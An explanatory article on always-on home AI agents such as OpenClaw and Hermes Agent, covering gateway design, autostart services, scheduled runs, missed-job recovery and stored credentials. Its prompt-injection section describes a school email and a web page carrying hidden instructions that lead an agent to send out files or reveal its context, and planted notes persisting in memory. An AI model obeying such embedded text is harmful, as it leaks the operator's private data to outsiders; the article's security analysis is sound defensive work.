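# Always-on personal AI agents on home hardware: security and reliability of services that start by themselves

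## What an always-on personal agent is

An always-on personal agent is a program that runs day and night on a computer in its owner's home, takes requests through an ordinary messaging app and carries them out using the owner's files, accounts and software. It is built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot only produces text, while the model in an agent also chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a mailbox, running a command, filling in a web form or sending a message. The operator is the person who owns the computer and on whose behalf the agent acts.

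The best-documented program of this kind is OpenClaw, which is free and open source. On his weblog page *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the programmer Simon Willison treats it as the leading example of a category that people have begun to call "Claws". These agents generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and can both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. Scheduling distinguishes them most from chatbots, because it lets them start work when nobody has written to them.

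### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison traced the later names through the project's version history: CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenClaw three days later. In under a month, the tool went from passing messages along to acting on them, and the project's description changed from a WhatsApp relay to a gateway for AI agents and then, on 19 December, to a "Personal AI Assistant".

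By mid-February 2026 the project had some 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. A star is a bookmark, so the figure measures interest rather than installations. Steinberger then announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over the project. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. According to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), it is numbered 2026.8.1 and changes installation, memory, skills, automations and security, among other things. In its announcement, OpenClaw counted 106 releases in the 230 days before work on 2.0 began and estimated that the new version contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Any description of OpenClaw's default behavior therefore needs a date, and the defaults given below come from the project's documentation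 as of October 2026.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, follows a similar pattern and adds a layer meant to let the agent improve from its own past work. NanoClaw is designed to have less code. After a quick look in February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, estimated its core at about 4,000 lines, small enough for one person to read. He also noted that it runs everything in containers by default. A container is one kind of sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can access.

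### The path of one message

In an example from OpenClaw's 2.0 announcement, the operator's brother asks which iPad she bought for their father. She is out, so she uses Telegram on her phone to tell the agent to find the receipt and send her brother the answer.

Her message passes through Telegram's servers to the gateway on her home machine. The gateway is the long-running process that connects the messaging apps, the language model and the agent's actions, and it holds the agent's settings. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine runs one gateway, which maintains every messaging connection (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage). A channel is any route by which text reaches the agent, including a mailbox that the agent reads. The gateway also accepts connections from the operator's control apps, by default only on loopback, the network address that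 only programs on the same machine can reach.

The gateway then matches the message to a session, which is a continuing conversation with a stored history, and places the message in a queue. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, each session handles one request at a time so that two messages sent in quick succession do not trigger commands that interfere with each other.

Before calling the model, the software assembles a context, all the text the model will receive for that turn. The context combines OpenClaw's base instructions, material from the agent's skills, files with standing instructions and notes, the conversation so far and the new message. freeCodeCamp, a site for programming tutorials, considers this assembly the most consequential engineering decision in such a system, because the model can access the history and its own capabilities only through the context. The assembly also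 affects security, because it puts text from very different sources into one document and the model has to distinguish which parts are instructions.

A skill is an add-on that teaches the agent a task. In OpenClaw, it is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which holds instructions in plain language, often with scripts alongside. OpenClaw's *Skills* lists three places the program loads skills from: the installation itself, a folder for the whole machine and the agent's own workspace. If two skills share a name, the program uses the one in the workspace. For the iPad request, a mail skill might explain which command searches the mailbox. Whoever wrote that skill wrote part of what the model reads, so a skill's origin matters as much as a program's.

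The context then goes over the internet to the company that runs the model. The model returns either a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular parameters. A tool is any action the model can call. In February 2026, Willison asked his own installation to list its tools, and the list included tools for reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands, managing background processes, searching the web and controlling a browser.

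The model requests a tool call, and the agent runtime, a component on the home machine, checks the parameters and executes the tool. In this example, the first call might be a shell command that searches the operator's mail for an Apple receipt. The runtime adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The model may then request to open one of the messages, and after that to send the brother an iMessage. The loop continues until the model returns text without a tool call. The gateway delivers that text to the operator's phone, and the exchange goes into the stored transcript.

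The runtime checks that a command's parameters have the form the tool expects, but not whether running the command is a good idea. OpenClaw also sets a generous default time limit of 172,800 seconds (48 hours) for a single attempt by a model, and the limit restarts for each backup model the operator has configured. A request sent from a phone can therefore keep a home machine busy long after the user has put the phone away.

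### What stays on disk, and whom the gateway trusts

Besides a transcript, the machine keeps the agent's persistent state, which consists of the memory, settings and skills that the software stores on disk and loads again in later sessions. Because of it, the operator does not have to explain twice who her brother is. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error or a planted sentence can also outlast its original conversation and affect later ones, including those on another channel or with another person.

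One analysis divides OpenClaw into the gateway, runtime, tools, skills and persistent sessions, and locates trust boundaries in all of them. A trust boundary is the line inside which the software assumes every user and program is entitled to full access. OpenClaw's own security guidance puts a single boundary around the entire gateway, which should serve either one operator or a team whose members trust each other. Under this guidance, users who might act against one another should have separate gateways with separate credentials. OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can change the gateway's files as a trusted operator. The label that assigns a message to a session is used to sort conversations and does not authorise users.

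This is a little at odds with the version 2.0 announcement, in which OpenClaw looks forward to people sharing an agent with their family or team. The software supports such sharing, but OpenClaw describes the named roles for teammates as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation. A household that shares one gateway should assume that each member can reach whatever the agent can reach.

### Why people run it at home

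An agent of this kind is useful only while it is on, and a laptop is often asleep. In February 2026, Willison noted that Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose desktop agent, ran scheduled tasks only while the computer was awake and the app was open. A missed task had to wait until the user came back. A small dedicated machine removes that limit cheaply. TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw* puts a Mac mini at 3 to 5 watts when idle, or one to two dollars of electricity a month, and an 8 GB Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer of about $80, at roughly 5 watts under typical load. A power cut, a broken internet connection or a system update that forces a reboot can still interrupt either machine.

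The main argument for the Mac is native access to apps. OpenClaw can use iMessage only through macOS, so an operator who wants it to handle her iMessages needs a Mac. TechRadar reports that the M4 Mac mini sold out at several retailers after OpenClaw became popular. Shares in Raspberry Pi's maker rose by as much as 42 per cent on one Tuesday in February 2026, during a two-day rally, though London traders told Reuters that the cause was unclear, and the chief executive had just bought stock.

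People also want to keep their data at home. The transcripts, memory and files are stored on the operator's own disk, but the language model usually runs elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Raspberry Pi* guide describes the board as just the gateway to models in the cloud, and advises against running a model on it because even small ones are too slow to be useful. Raspberry Pi, the company, is more hopeful in its introduction to OpenClaw, which describes local models on the board as a way to keep data private and avoid fees, though it says they may not match large cloud models. TechRadar agrees with OpenClaw's guide. A Mac mini with more memory can run models of moderate size, and some operators use one for this. For everyone else, each turn sends the assembled context to an outside company. In the iPad example, the search ran at home, but the text of the receipt left the house when the model had to read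 it.

Another reason Raspberry Pi gives for using a standalone device is that an agent installed on the main computer gets deep access to everything there. A reader fairly objected in a comment on the article that the device is still on the same home network as the computers people use for banking. A second machine keeps the agent from directly reaching the main computer's disk, but it doesn't protect the accounts whose passwords the agent holds, which may be more valuable than the files on the disk.

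### Prompt injection

OpenClaw suggests a simple workflow in which the agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when something important arrives. Suppose an email about a class trip ends with a request that the assistant reading it forward the file packing-list.pdf to a given address. A human reader would find the request odd and ignore it, but the model receives it in the same context as the operator's request and may respond with a tool call that sends the file.

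Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) calls it indirect prompt injection when the instruction is hidden in material that the agent processes for some other purpose. In the paper's example, the operator asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to disclose what else is in the agent's context. If the model complies, the operator's request no longer determines what the agent does.

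The packing list does no harm to anyone, but the mechanism would be the same for a tax return. Unlike in an ordinary break-in, the sender of the email doesn't guess a password or exploit a programming error, and every component works as its developers built it. A gateway that listens only on loopback doesn't keep the email out, because the email arrives through a channel the operator opened on purpose. Jin and colleagues list other ways in, including group chat posts, documents and third-party skills. In each case, somebody other than the operator writes text that the agent is likely to read.

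If the agent saves the planted instruction to its long-term memory, later sessions may retrieve it. Wang and colleagues note that the instruction can keep influencing the agent long after its original source has disappeared.

### What automatic start adds

All of this applies equally to an agent that someone opens by hand in a terminal window. It has the same tools, and its model can misread the same email. But when the operator closes the window, the process stops, and nothing on the machine is using her login tokens any more.

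An autostarted service is a background program that the operating system starts at login or boot and usually restarts after a crash. On a Raspberry Pi, OpenClaw's service restarts five seconds after it stops and, with one extra setting, keeps running after the operator logs out. Its credentials (the API keys, tokens and passwords that give it access to the operator's accounts) therefore stay loaded at all hours. Anyone who can write to the inbox it watches can send text to the model at any time, and a timer can start a run without any message.

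The operator may be asleep at that hour. If she were sitting at the terminal, she could see an unexpected command appear and interrupt it, but in bed she learns of it only from the result. Even when she is awake, she mostly sees what the agent sends to her phone, which is a summary of its actions written by the same model that chose them. The lack of supervision is hard to fix because people want an agent that works without it. An agent that waited for its owner to wake up before checking the school's email would be of little use on the morning of the trip.

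Restarting also fixes less than it does for most home electronics. It can clear a hung process or restore a lost connection, but OpenClaw's memory, settings and workspace survive a reboot. If a bad note or a malicious skill caused the fault, the service loads that note or skill again when it starts.

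## How the service starts, restarts and schedules work

An always-on home agent needs something to restart it after a power cut or crash, and OpenClaw leaves most of that to the operating system. OpenClaw's *Daemon* lists the service managers that can run the gateway: launchd on macOS, systemd on Linux and Task Scheduler on Windows. They start programs at different moments and have different restart rules, so the same agent can be running on one machine when it is unavailable on another. Product documentation is good evidence of how the developers intend this to work but weaker evidence of how often it fails, though OpenClaw's troubleshooting guides describe several failures in detail.

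### Starting at login or at boot

macOS has two kinds of background job. A LaunchAgent belongs to one user and starts when that user logs in. A LaunchDaemon belongs to the whole machine and starts at boot, before anybody has logged in. OpenClaw installs a LaunchAgent, so after a reboot a Mac mini on a shelf runs no agent until its owner's account is logged in. A LaunchDaemon would close that gap, but it runs outside the user's session, and an agent that operates the Messages app for its owner needs that session.

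Installing the Mac app does not create either kind of job. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, in its late 2026 version, the gateway on a fresh setup starts and stops with the app. The app hands the gateway to launchd only after the operator turns on "Keep OpenClaw running when the app is closed". After that, quitting the app no longer stops the gateway. Installing the service from the command line creates the LaunchAgent straight away. Two Macs with the same version of OpenClaw can therefore behave differently when their owners quit the app.

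On Linux, OpenClaw installs a systemd user service by default, according to OpenClaw's *Linux app* (May 2026). A user service depends on the user's own copy of systemd, which starts at the user's first login and ends when the last session closes, according to *User unit* in ArchWiki, the Arch Linux community manual. If an operator sets up a Raspberry Pi over a remote connection, the agent may work only until she disconnects, because systemd then stops the gateway along with her session.

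On Linux, a systemd setting called lingering starts a user's services right after boot and keeps them running when nobody is logged in. *fix: enable systemd lingering for gateway*, a code change made when the software was still called Clawdbot, added an answer for Linux users whose gateway stopped after they logged out. In the same answer, the project advised macOS and Windows users to stay logged in because it did not set up services that run without a user session on those systems.

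A system service starts at boot and belongs to no login session, so it does not need lingering. OpenClaw recommends one for shared or always-on servers. Hermes Agent also installs a user service by default and offers a boot-time system service on Linux, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. Under systemd, Hermes runs each due job in a separate worker process so that restarting the gateway does not kill a job halfway through. This separation needs a user session for the account that runs the gateway, which lingering can provide. Without one, Hermes by default logs a warning and runs the job anyway, but restarting the gateway then kills the job.

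On Windows, Task Scheduler runs a small supervising program that waits for the gateway to exit and passes on its exit result. OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service* notes that the task's restart policy applies only to failures, so a gateway that exits normally stays stopped.

| Setup | When the gateway starts | After the user logs out |
|---|---|---|
| macOS app, fresh setup | With the app | Stops |
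| macOS LaunchAgent | At login | Stops |
| macOS LaunchDaemon (set up by hand) | At boot | Keeps running |
| systemd user service | At first login | Stops with the last session |
| systemd user service with lingering | At boot | Keeps running |
| systemd system service | At boot | Keeps running |
| Windows scheduled task, as OpenClaw sets it up | At login | Stops |

### Disk encryption and the power cut

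FileVault, the full-disk encryption in macOS, keeps the user's data locked after a restart until somebody enters an account password. If the power fails overnight and then returns, the Mac restarts and waits at the password prompt. The LaunchAgent cannot start because nobody has logged in, and a LaunchDaemon cannot start a gateway whose program and credentials are still on the locked volume. Automatic login does not help, because macOS turns it off when FileVault is on.

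A Linux machine that asks for a disk passphrase at boot has the same problem. With lingering enabled, systemd starts the user's services without a login, but it cannot read the user's files until somebody unlocks the disk.

If an operator turns FileVault off and automatic login on, the agent will restart by itself after every power cut. But anyone who steals the Mac mini can then plug it in elsewhere and find the operator's mail account and messaging apps already open. A few more hours of service a year don't justify that risk on a computer whose main purpose is to hold login tokens. Most households are probably better off keeping the encryption and accepting that the agent stays down until someone types the password. A small backup battery can keep the computer running through short power cuts, and the operator can schedule system updates for when she is home to type the password.

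### Restarting after a crash

A service manager has to keep restarting a crashed program long enough to outlast a temporary fault, such as a router reboot. If the fault is permanent, the same approach leads to an endless loop of restarts. OpenClaw's setups differ in how persistently they restart the program.

When the Mac app itself runs the gateway, it restarts a crashed gateway after 1 second, then after 2, 4 and 8 seconds. At the fifth rapid failure, it stops restarting the gateway and shows the error with the end of the log. The count resets once the gateway has run normally for one minute. The four waits total only 15 seconds, so a gateway that crashes immediately on every start soon stays down, and the error appears on a computer that may have no monitor attached.

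The Linux service file, by contrast, configures systemd to always restart the gateway after five seconds and sets no limit of its own on the number of attempts. A gateway that crashes immediately on starting could restart about 17,000 times a day. This rule is better for a fault that clears by itself, but restarting doesn't fix a damaged settings file.

For the LaunchAgent, OpenClaw relies on a launchd option called KeepAlive, which is meant to restart the process whenever it exits. OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process* describes a case in which the restart can fail. An idle Mac mini briefly enters maintenance sleep, and its Wi-Fi switches off for a moment. If the gateway tries to open a connection then, it gets a network error, which crashed the whole process in releases before 2026.5.26. According to OpenClaw, macOS can stop applying KeepAlive after a burst of such crashes, under a protective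 rule that Apple does not document. The gateway then stays down until someone logs in, opens the dashboard or restarts it by command.

This fault is confusing for the operator because opening the dashboard wakes the gateway. Her agent stops responding on Telegram for an hour or more, but when she checks the status page, it shows no problem. The evidence is in the crash reports and the Mac's sleep log, which have matching times.

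Since version 2026.5.26, OpenClaw logs these network errors as warnings and keeps running. OpenClaw also advises turning off the sleep features on a Mac meant to run as a server, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. It further suggests adding a watchdog, a small script that checks every five minutes whether the gateway is running and starts it if not. The watchdog needs some care, because improvised jobs that start, stop or restart the gateway can create restart loops, and OpenClaw warns against them elsewhere. The suggested script reduces this risk by acting only when launchd reports that the gateway is not running.

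Duplicate jobs cause another kind of loop. Besides the gateway, OpenClaw can install a "node" service, which makes a machine's features available remotely. If a Mac has LaunchAgents for both, each passes on a marker showing that launchd is in charge. A process that finds the marker may try to hand its restart back to launchd while another copy still occupies the gateway's network port. The new copy cannot use the port and exits, launchd starts it again, and the cycle repeats every few seconds. Health checks alternate between healthy and unavailable, and incoming messages stall even though the service appears to be running. OpenClaw's test is to list the gateway's process number four times over about thirty seconds. If the number keeps changing, the gateway is looping.

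Memory is another common limit on a small board. When a Linux machine runs out, the kernel picks a process to kill. The gateway holds all the sessions and messaging connections, so OpenClaw marks the commands and browsers it starts as the processes the kernel should preferably kill instead. This makes the gateway more likely to survive, but the task using the killed process fails partway through.

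Even when a service restarts correctly, its files may be in bad condition. OpenClaw advises against keeping its state folder in iCloud Drive or any other synced folder, because sync delays and file locks can affect sessions, credentials and the gateway's state. Even a careful operator could easily make this mistake, since a synced folder looks like a free backup. OpenClaw's repair command, `openclaw doctor`, warns about the common cases.

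All of these restarts happen without the operator's involvement, which also affects how she turns the agent off. On a Mac, an ordinary stop does not by itself last through a reboot, so she needs an extra option to keep the agent off.

### Runs that no message started

A scheduled run is a turn of the agent started by a timer in the gateway, without a message from the operator. In both OpenClaw and Hermes, the scheduler is part of the gateway, so scheduled runs don't start on time while the gateway is down. Hermes checks for due jobs once a minute.

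The best-known scheduled run is OpenClaw's heartbeat. As of July 2026, OpenClaw ran the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the operator had connected it to Anthropic's models through a login or token. Each time, the software sent the model a standard instruction to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it. If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply HEARTBEAT_OK, which the software discarded. The heartbeat ran day and night unless the operator set quiet hours. The software skipped the run if the checklist was empty, but if the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do.

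The standard message also contained the instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats," but the software cannot make the language model obey it. The agent could repeat old tasks because the heartbeat ran by default in its main conversation, which included all the old requests. Including this history also made heartbeats expensive, because model companies charge by the token, or word fragment. OpenClaw estimated that a run with the full history could use about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens compared with at most 240,000.

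By default, the July version did not send heartbeat results to any messaging app, so the agent could search the mailbox, edit a file and finish without a message reaching the operator's phone.

OpenClaw then changed the heartbeat in stages. Version 2026.8.1, released at the end of August, moved heartbeat schedules into the general scheduler, which the project now calls Automations. According to the release notes (OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*), it also stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md while running, so operators with an existing file had to run the repair command to carry its contents over. In September, OpenClaw still described the heartbeat as a special system-owned monitor that ran every 30 minutes by default. In the late 2026 version, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* treats it as an ordinary job that the operator can edit, disable or delete.

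After the change, first-time setup still creates one active job, called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different interval. The job waits until the agent is idle, uses the main conversation and sends anything noteworthy to the owner as a direct message. If the owner deletes the job, it stays deleted after restarts and repeated repairs. The change makes these runs more visible, but by default the agent still wakes 48 times a day without being asked. The conversion also removed a filter against repeated notifications, so people with old heartbeats may receive the same update several times.

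Other jobs come from the operator's requests. If she asks for much the same thing several times, OpenClaw's agent may offer to schedule it. The agent restates the job in plain words for her to confirm, such as a summary every weekday at 07:00, then runs it once immediately so that she sees real output. The new job is made active at once because, as OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains, the scheduler reports repeated failures of an active job, but nothing monitors a disabled job whose confirmation never comes.

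Scheduled work also has its own time limits. OpenClaw normally stops a job in a separate session after 60 minutes, compared with 48 hours for other requests. Hermes instead stops a job after 600 seconds of inactivity by default, so a job that keeps calling tools can run for hours. When a recurring job keeps failing, OpenClaw waits longer between attempts, from 30 seconds up to an hour, and disables the job after ten consecutive failures. After three failures, Hermes prompts the operator, who decides whether to fix, pause or remove the job.

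### Jobs missed while the machine was off

If the power fails at midnight and the operator doesn't enter her disk password until 10:00, the agent misses a daily briefing at 07:00, a one-time reminder at 08:00 and twenty half-hourly checks.

OpenClaw runs missed jobs by default. The scheduler moves overdue jobs that call the model to times shortly after the gateway starts, so they don't all run at startup. An operator who doesn't want stale briefings can set `skipMissedJobs` to true, which moves missed recurring jobs to their next regular time, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. Missed one-time jobs run under either setting, so the 08:00 reminder arrives two hours late.

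Hermes gives each recurring job a grace period of half its interval, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. A job that is late by less than its grace period still runs. The 07:00 briefing is three hours late, which exceeds the maximum. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, Hermes then replaces all the missed runs with one catch-up run, unless the operator has turned catch-up off. The company's user guide says instead that Hermes runs late jobs only within the grace period, in which case the briefing would not run at all. Because the two documents conflict, an operator who depends on a morning job would need to test what her version does. Under the rule in *Cron Internals*, one run replaces the twenty missed half-hourly checks, which is sensible because checking the same inbox twenty times would find nothing more than checking it once.

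One-time reminders fare worst under Hermes. If one is more than two minutes late, Hermes cancels it and records the reason. This avoids sending a useless late reminder to leave for the airport, but it would also cancel a reminder to pay a bill because of a three-minute reboot.

### The email that may already have gone out

A job that was interrupted is harder to handle than one that never began. Suppose the operator has scheduled a one-time job for 07:00 to email the plumber and confirm Thursday's appointment. The agent writes the email and calls a mail command, and the mail provider accepts the message, but the power fails before the gateway saves that the job is finished. After the restart, the scheduler's record can look the same as if the power had failed before the email was sent.

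If the software marks the job as done before sending the email, a crash between the two steps loses the email, but if it sends first, a crash can lead it to send the email twice. The software can't avoid both errors by reordering the steps, because it can't update its own disk and a company's mail server in one indivisible step. The mail server could reject duplicates if each request carried a unique number that the server remembered, but ordinary email doesn't guarantee this.

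Hermes generally risks losing a run rather than repeating it. For a recurring job, it moves the next scheduled time forward before the run starts, so a crash cannot trigger the same occurrence again at every restart. It also leaves a temporary mark until a worker claims the job. If the process dies before the claim, the job cannot have had any outside effect yet, so Hermes puts the occurrence back once. If the process dies after the claim, the agent may already have acted, so Hermes marks the attempt as unknown and never reruns it automatically.

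Before a scheduled job sends a message or delivers its final result, OpenClaw records the attempt on disk. If a one-time job is interrupted and its record proves that delivery of the result had not started, OpenClaw runs the job again after the restart. If the record shows an attempt, the job stays disabled and its delivery is marked "Unknown", even if the crash came just before the message was sent.

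According to OpenClaw, this protection covers only the messages that OpenClaw itself delivers, not other things the agent might do with a tool, such as running a script or a command. The plumber's email went out through a mail command, so OpenClaw may find no record of the delivery and run the job again.

| Moment of the power cut | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| The run has begun, but the mail command has not sent the email | No rerun, so the plumber receives nothing | Rerun, so the plumber receives one email |
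| The mail command has sent the email, but the job is not marked as done | No rerun, so the plumber receives one email | Rerun, so the plumber may receive two emails |
| The gateway may have begun to send the operator a report of the result | Outcome unknown, no second report | Outcome unknown, no second report |

These outcomes are inferred from the documented rules rather than observed in a test. The language model adds uncertainty because a second run does not repeat the first run's steps exactly. The agent might look in the sent folder, find the earlier email and stop, or it might email the plumber again in different words and propose a different time.

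Neither policy is right for every job. A second weather summary is a small nuisance, but a second bank transfer could be expensive, and a lost tax reminder could be worse than either. The scheduler stores a job's time and text but not how much harm a mistake would do, so the operator has to allow for that when she writes the job. For example, she can tell the agent to check the sent folder before it writes to anyone. This helps in most cases, but it is again an instruction that the model may not follow.

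If a recurring job fails because the network is down and the agent has not yet made any call to the model, Hermes tries again after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. Repeating the job is safe in this case because the agent has received no instructions from the model and so cannot have sent anything.

These rules depend on records that can be lost. Hermes does not run a job if it cannot write to its job store, such as when the disk is full, because it could not tell later that the job had run. Nous Research also warns that restoring an old backup can remove the evidence that a job was completed. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.8.1 list fixes for finished jobs that ran again after a restart, duplicate runs after an operator re-enabled a job, and scheduled deliveries that went missing or arrived twice. These fixes show that earlier releases both missed and repeated work, but not how many people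 were affected. According to the same notes, the scheduler's recovery cannot ensure that actions in outside systems happen exactly once.

### How small risks add up

An agent that runs every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day and 17,520 times a year. At that rate, even a very reliable agent has many chances to do harm, such as deleting the wrong file or sending a private document to a stranger.

If each run has a probability *p* of a harmful action and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over a year, this is about 83 per cent if *p* is 1 in 10,000, and about 16 per cent if *p* is 1 in 100,000.

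| Schedule | Runs in a year | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 17,520 | 83% | 16% |
| Every hour | 8,760 | 58% | 8% |
| Once a day | 365 | 4% | 0.4% |

At the higher rate, an agent that runs every half hour is more likely than not to have taken a harmful action after about 144 days. A weekend trial covers 96 runs and has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of including a harmful action, so a trial without one is little evidence that the agent will be safe over a year.

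Both rates are illustrative. The true rate depends on the model, the tools it can use and what arrives in the inbox, and a run that finds an empty checklist and stops carries almost no risk. The operator controls the schedule directly, and moving a check from every half hour to once a day cuts the number of runs from 48 a day to one.

Independence between runs is also an assumption, and probably wrong. Successive runs use the same model and instructions and much of the same stored state, so a mistake in one run makes a similar mistake in the next more likely, especially if harmful text is in the agent's memory. If the average rate of harmful runs stays the same, this clustering lowers the chance that a given household has any in a year. But a household that does have one may have the same mistake every half hour until somebody notices.

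## What the agent may do and which credentials it holds

The damage one bad run can do depends on which commands the agent may run and which accounts it can log in to. OpenClaw gives the agent broad freedom in both respects by default. Other agents have different defaults. NanoClaw, for example, puts its agent in a container.

### Commands without approval

In OpenClaw, the `security` setting limits which shell commands the model may run, and `ask` determines whether the gateway waits for a person's approval. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the default for a single trusted operator is `security` "full" and `ask` "off", which lets the agent run any command on the gateway's machine without approval. OpenClaw calls this default intentional and does not consider it a vulnerability in itself.

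A command the agent runs has the same rights as the account that runs the gateway. If the operator uses her ordinary account on the Mac mini, the agent can generally reach her documents, her browser's saved sessions and the key files that log her in to other machines. It cannot open another user's private files unless it also has administrator rights. If she pairs her laptop with the gateway as a node, OpenClaw also treats the gateway's actions on the laptop as those of a trusted operator. If she bought the Mac mini to keep the agent off her laptop, pairing them removes part of that separation.

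By default, an agent with the message tool can also send messages across conversations and services, according to OpenClaw's *Security* as of October 2026. An instruction planted in a school email could therefore make the agent send a file out through WhatsApp.

By default, an agent that has tools and no sandbox can also list, search and read the sessions of every agent on its gateway. If a household runs one agent for the parents and another for a teenager's homework, the homework agent could look up what the parents asked about their mortgage. The operator can restrict this access with the `tools.sessions.visibility` setting. Sandboxing only the parents' agent would not hide its transcripts, because a sandbox restricts what that agent can read, not which other agents can read its sessions.

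### What lies in the state directory

OpenClaw keeps most of its state in `~/.openclaw`, a hidden folder in the operator's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in this folder may contain secrets or private data. It lists the main files, including those that hold tokens for services connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services). The last two columns of the table below are based on how each kind of credential generally works.

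| What the folder holds | Where | What a thief could do | How to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API keys and logins | Each agent's database, the settings file or `.env` | Use the model at the operator's expense | Delete the key or end the login at the model company |
| WhatsApp login | `credentials/whatsapp/` | Read and send messages from the linked account | Remove the linked device in WhatsApp on the phone |
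| Telegram or Discord bot token | Usually `openclaw.json` or an environment variable | Receive messages meant for the bot and write under its name | Issue a new token through Telegram's BotFather or Discord's developer site |
| MCP login tokens | `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Use the connected service within the token's permissions | Withdraw the agent's access in that service's account settings |
| Gateway token or password | `openclaw.json` | Control the agent, if the thief can reach the gateway | Set a new one and restart the gateway |
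| Pairing lists | `credentials/` | See who may write to the agent or, with write access, add a name | Remove the unwanted entry |
| Transcripts | Each agent's database, with older files in `sessions/` | Read private messages, file contents and pasted passwords | Not possible, so replace any password that appears in them |
| Optional secrets file | `secrets.json` | Use every key in the file | Replace each key at the service that issued it |

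A stolen model key mostly costs money, and a spending limit can cap the loss. A thief with a Telegram bot token could message the operator as the agent and ask for a password, but he could not use the token to pose as the operator and give the agent orders. The WhatsApp login is more dangerous if it belongs to the operator's own number, because the thief could then message her brother as her and ask for money.

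Stealing an agent's credentials or linked accounts sometimes takes very little skill. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronicle of OpenClaw's security problems, recounts a case found by Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester. Somebody had connected a Signal account to a control server that anyone on the internet could read, and the server displayed the link for adding a new device. Anyone who tapped that link on a phone with Signal installed could get full access to the account. Krebs on Security (2026) reports O'Reilly's warning that a misconfigured web interface can also let outsiders read the agent's complete configuration file, including every credential the agent uses.

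A stolen credential keeps working until the service that issued it cancels it, so deleting it from the home machine does not stop the thief. A copied WhatsApp login may appear in the phone's list of linked devices as the agent's own entry, so a normal-looking list is weak evidence that nobody has copied it. OpenClaw's guidance for a suspected compromise is to contain the problem first and then replace the credentials. This order matters because a malicious skill that is still running when the operator enters new keys can read those too.

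She also has to know which credentials the agent holds, which the new setup makes less obvious. Version 2.0 scans the computer for existing AI logins and keys, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026). A new operator may therefore get a working agent without typing a password or listing what she would have to cancel after a theft.

Transcripts are harder to track than keys because copies exist in several places. Version 2.0 moved them from separate text files into SQLite, a single-file database format, but older transcript files can remain on an upgraded machine. Pogorelec also notes that the browser app saves an unencrypted snapshot of transcripts in the browser's profile. An operator who opens the app on her laptop may therefore leave part of her conversations there, outside the folder she protects. OpenClaw always removes recognised secrets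 from logs and transcripts, and operators cannot turn this off. It can still miss a secret that doesn't look like one, such as a door code in an ordinary sentence.

### File permissions and secret references

OpenClaw recommends permission 700 for the state folder and 600 for the files in it. With these settings, only the account that owns the files and an administrator can open or change them. The repair command, `openclaw doctor`, can warn about looser permissions and offer to tighten them.

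On a shared family Mac, this keeps a teenager with a separate account from opening the parents' transcripts directly. It doesn't stop programs that run under the operator's own account, which by default include the agent's commands and any script that comes with a skill. Auth0, which sells login and identity services, writes in *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* that a campaign of malicious skills targeted one such file of plaintext keys.

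A secret reference is an entry in the settings file that gives the location of a key instead of the key itself. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* lists four kinds of source: an environment variable, a file, an outside program such as a password manager, and OpenClaw's own secret store. The gateway looks up all the references it needs when it starts and keeps the values in memory, so a later outage at the password manager does not interrupt the agent's work. The operator can also show her settings file to someone helping her without revealing her keys.

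In a 2026 post on the project's weblog, Steinberger presents OpenClaw as having moved from "please be careful" to using references to credentials, so that the credentials themselves do not end up in prompts, logs or stored state. References are optional for each credential, and plaintext keys still work. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, references "are not a process-isolation boundary". A shell command can still print a key if an old copy remains in a file that the agent can read. Backups and forgotten copies of the settings also count as live secrets. The command `openclaw secrets audit --check` looks for plaintext left in the usual files, and the project considers the move complete only when it finds none. Login tokens that a service renews periodically don't fit the scheme and need some other protection.

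References also complicate automatic start, because the gateway won't start if it can't find a secret it needs. If the power fails at night and the password manager then waits for a fingerprint, the agent stays down until morning. OpenClaw's recipe for the password manager Bitwarden avoids this by giving the gateway service its own access token. But the service needs that token at every start, so in practice the token is often stored on the same disk. The operator then has one exposed token that gives access to the other keys, instead of a dozen exposed keys. This is an improvement, since she can cancel one token quickly, but a program that can read the token can still get the keys.

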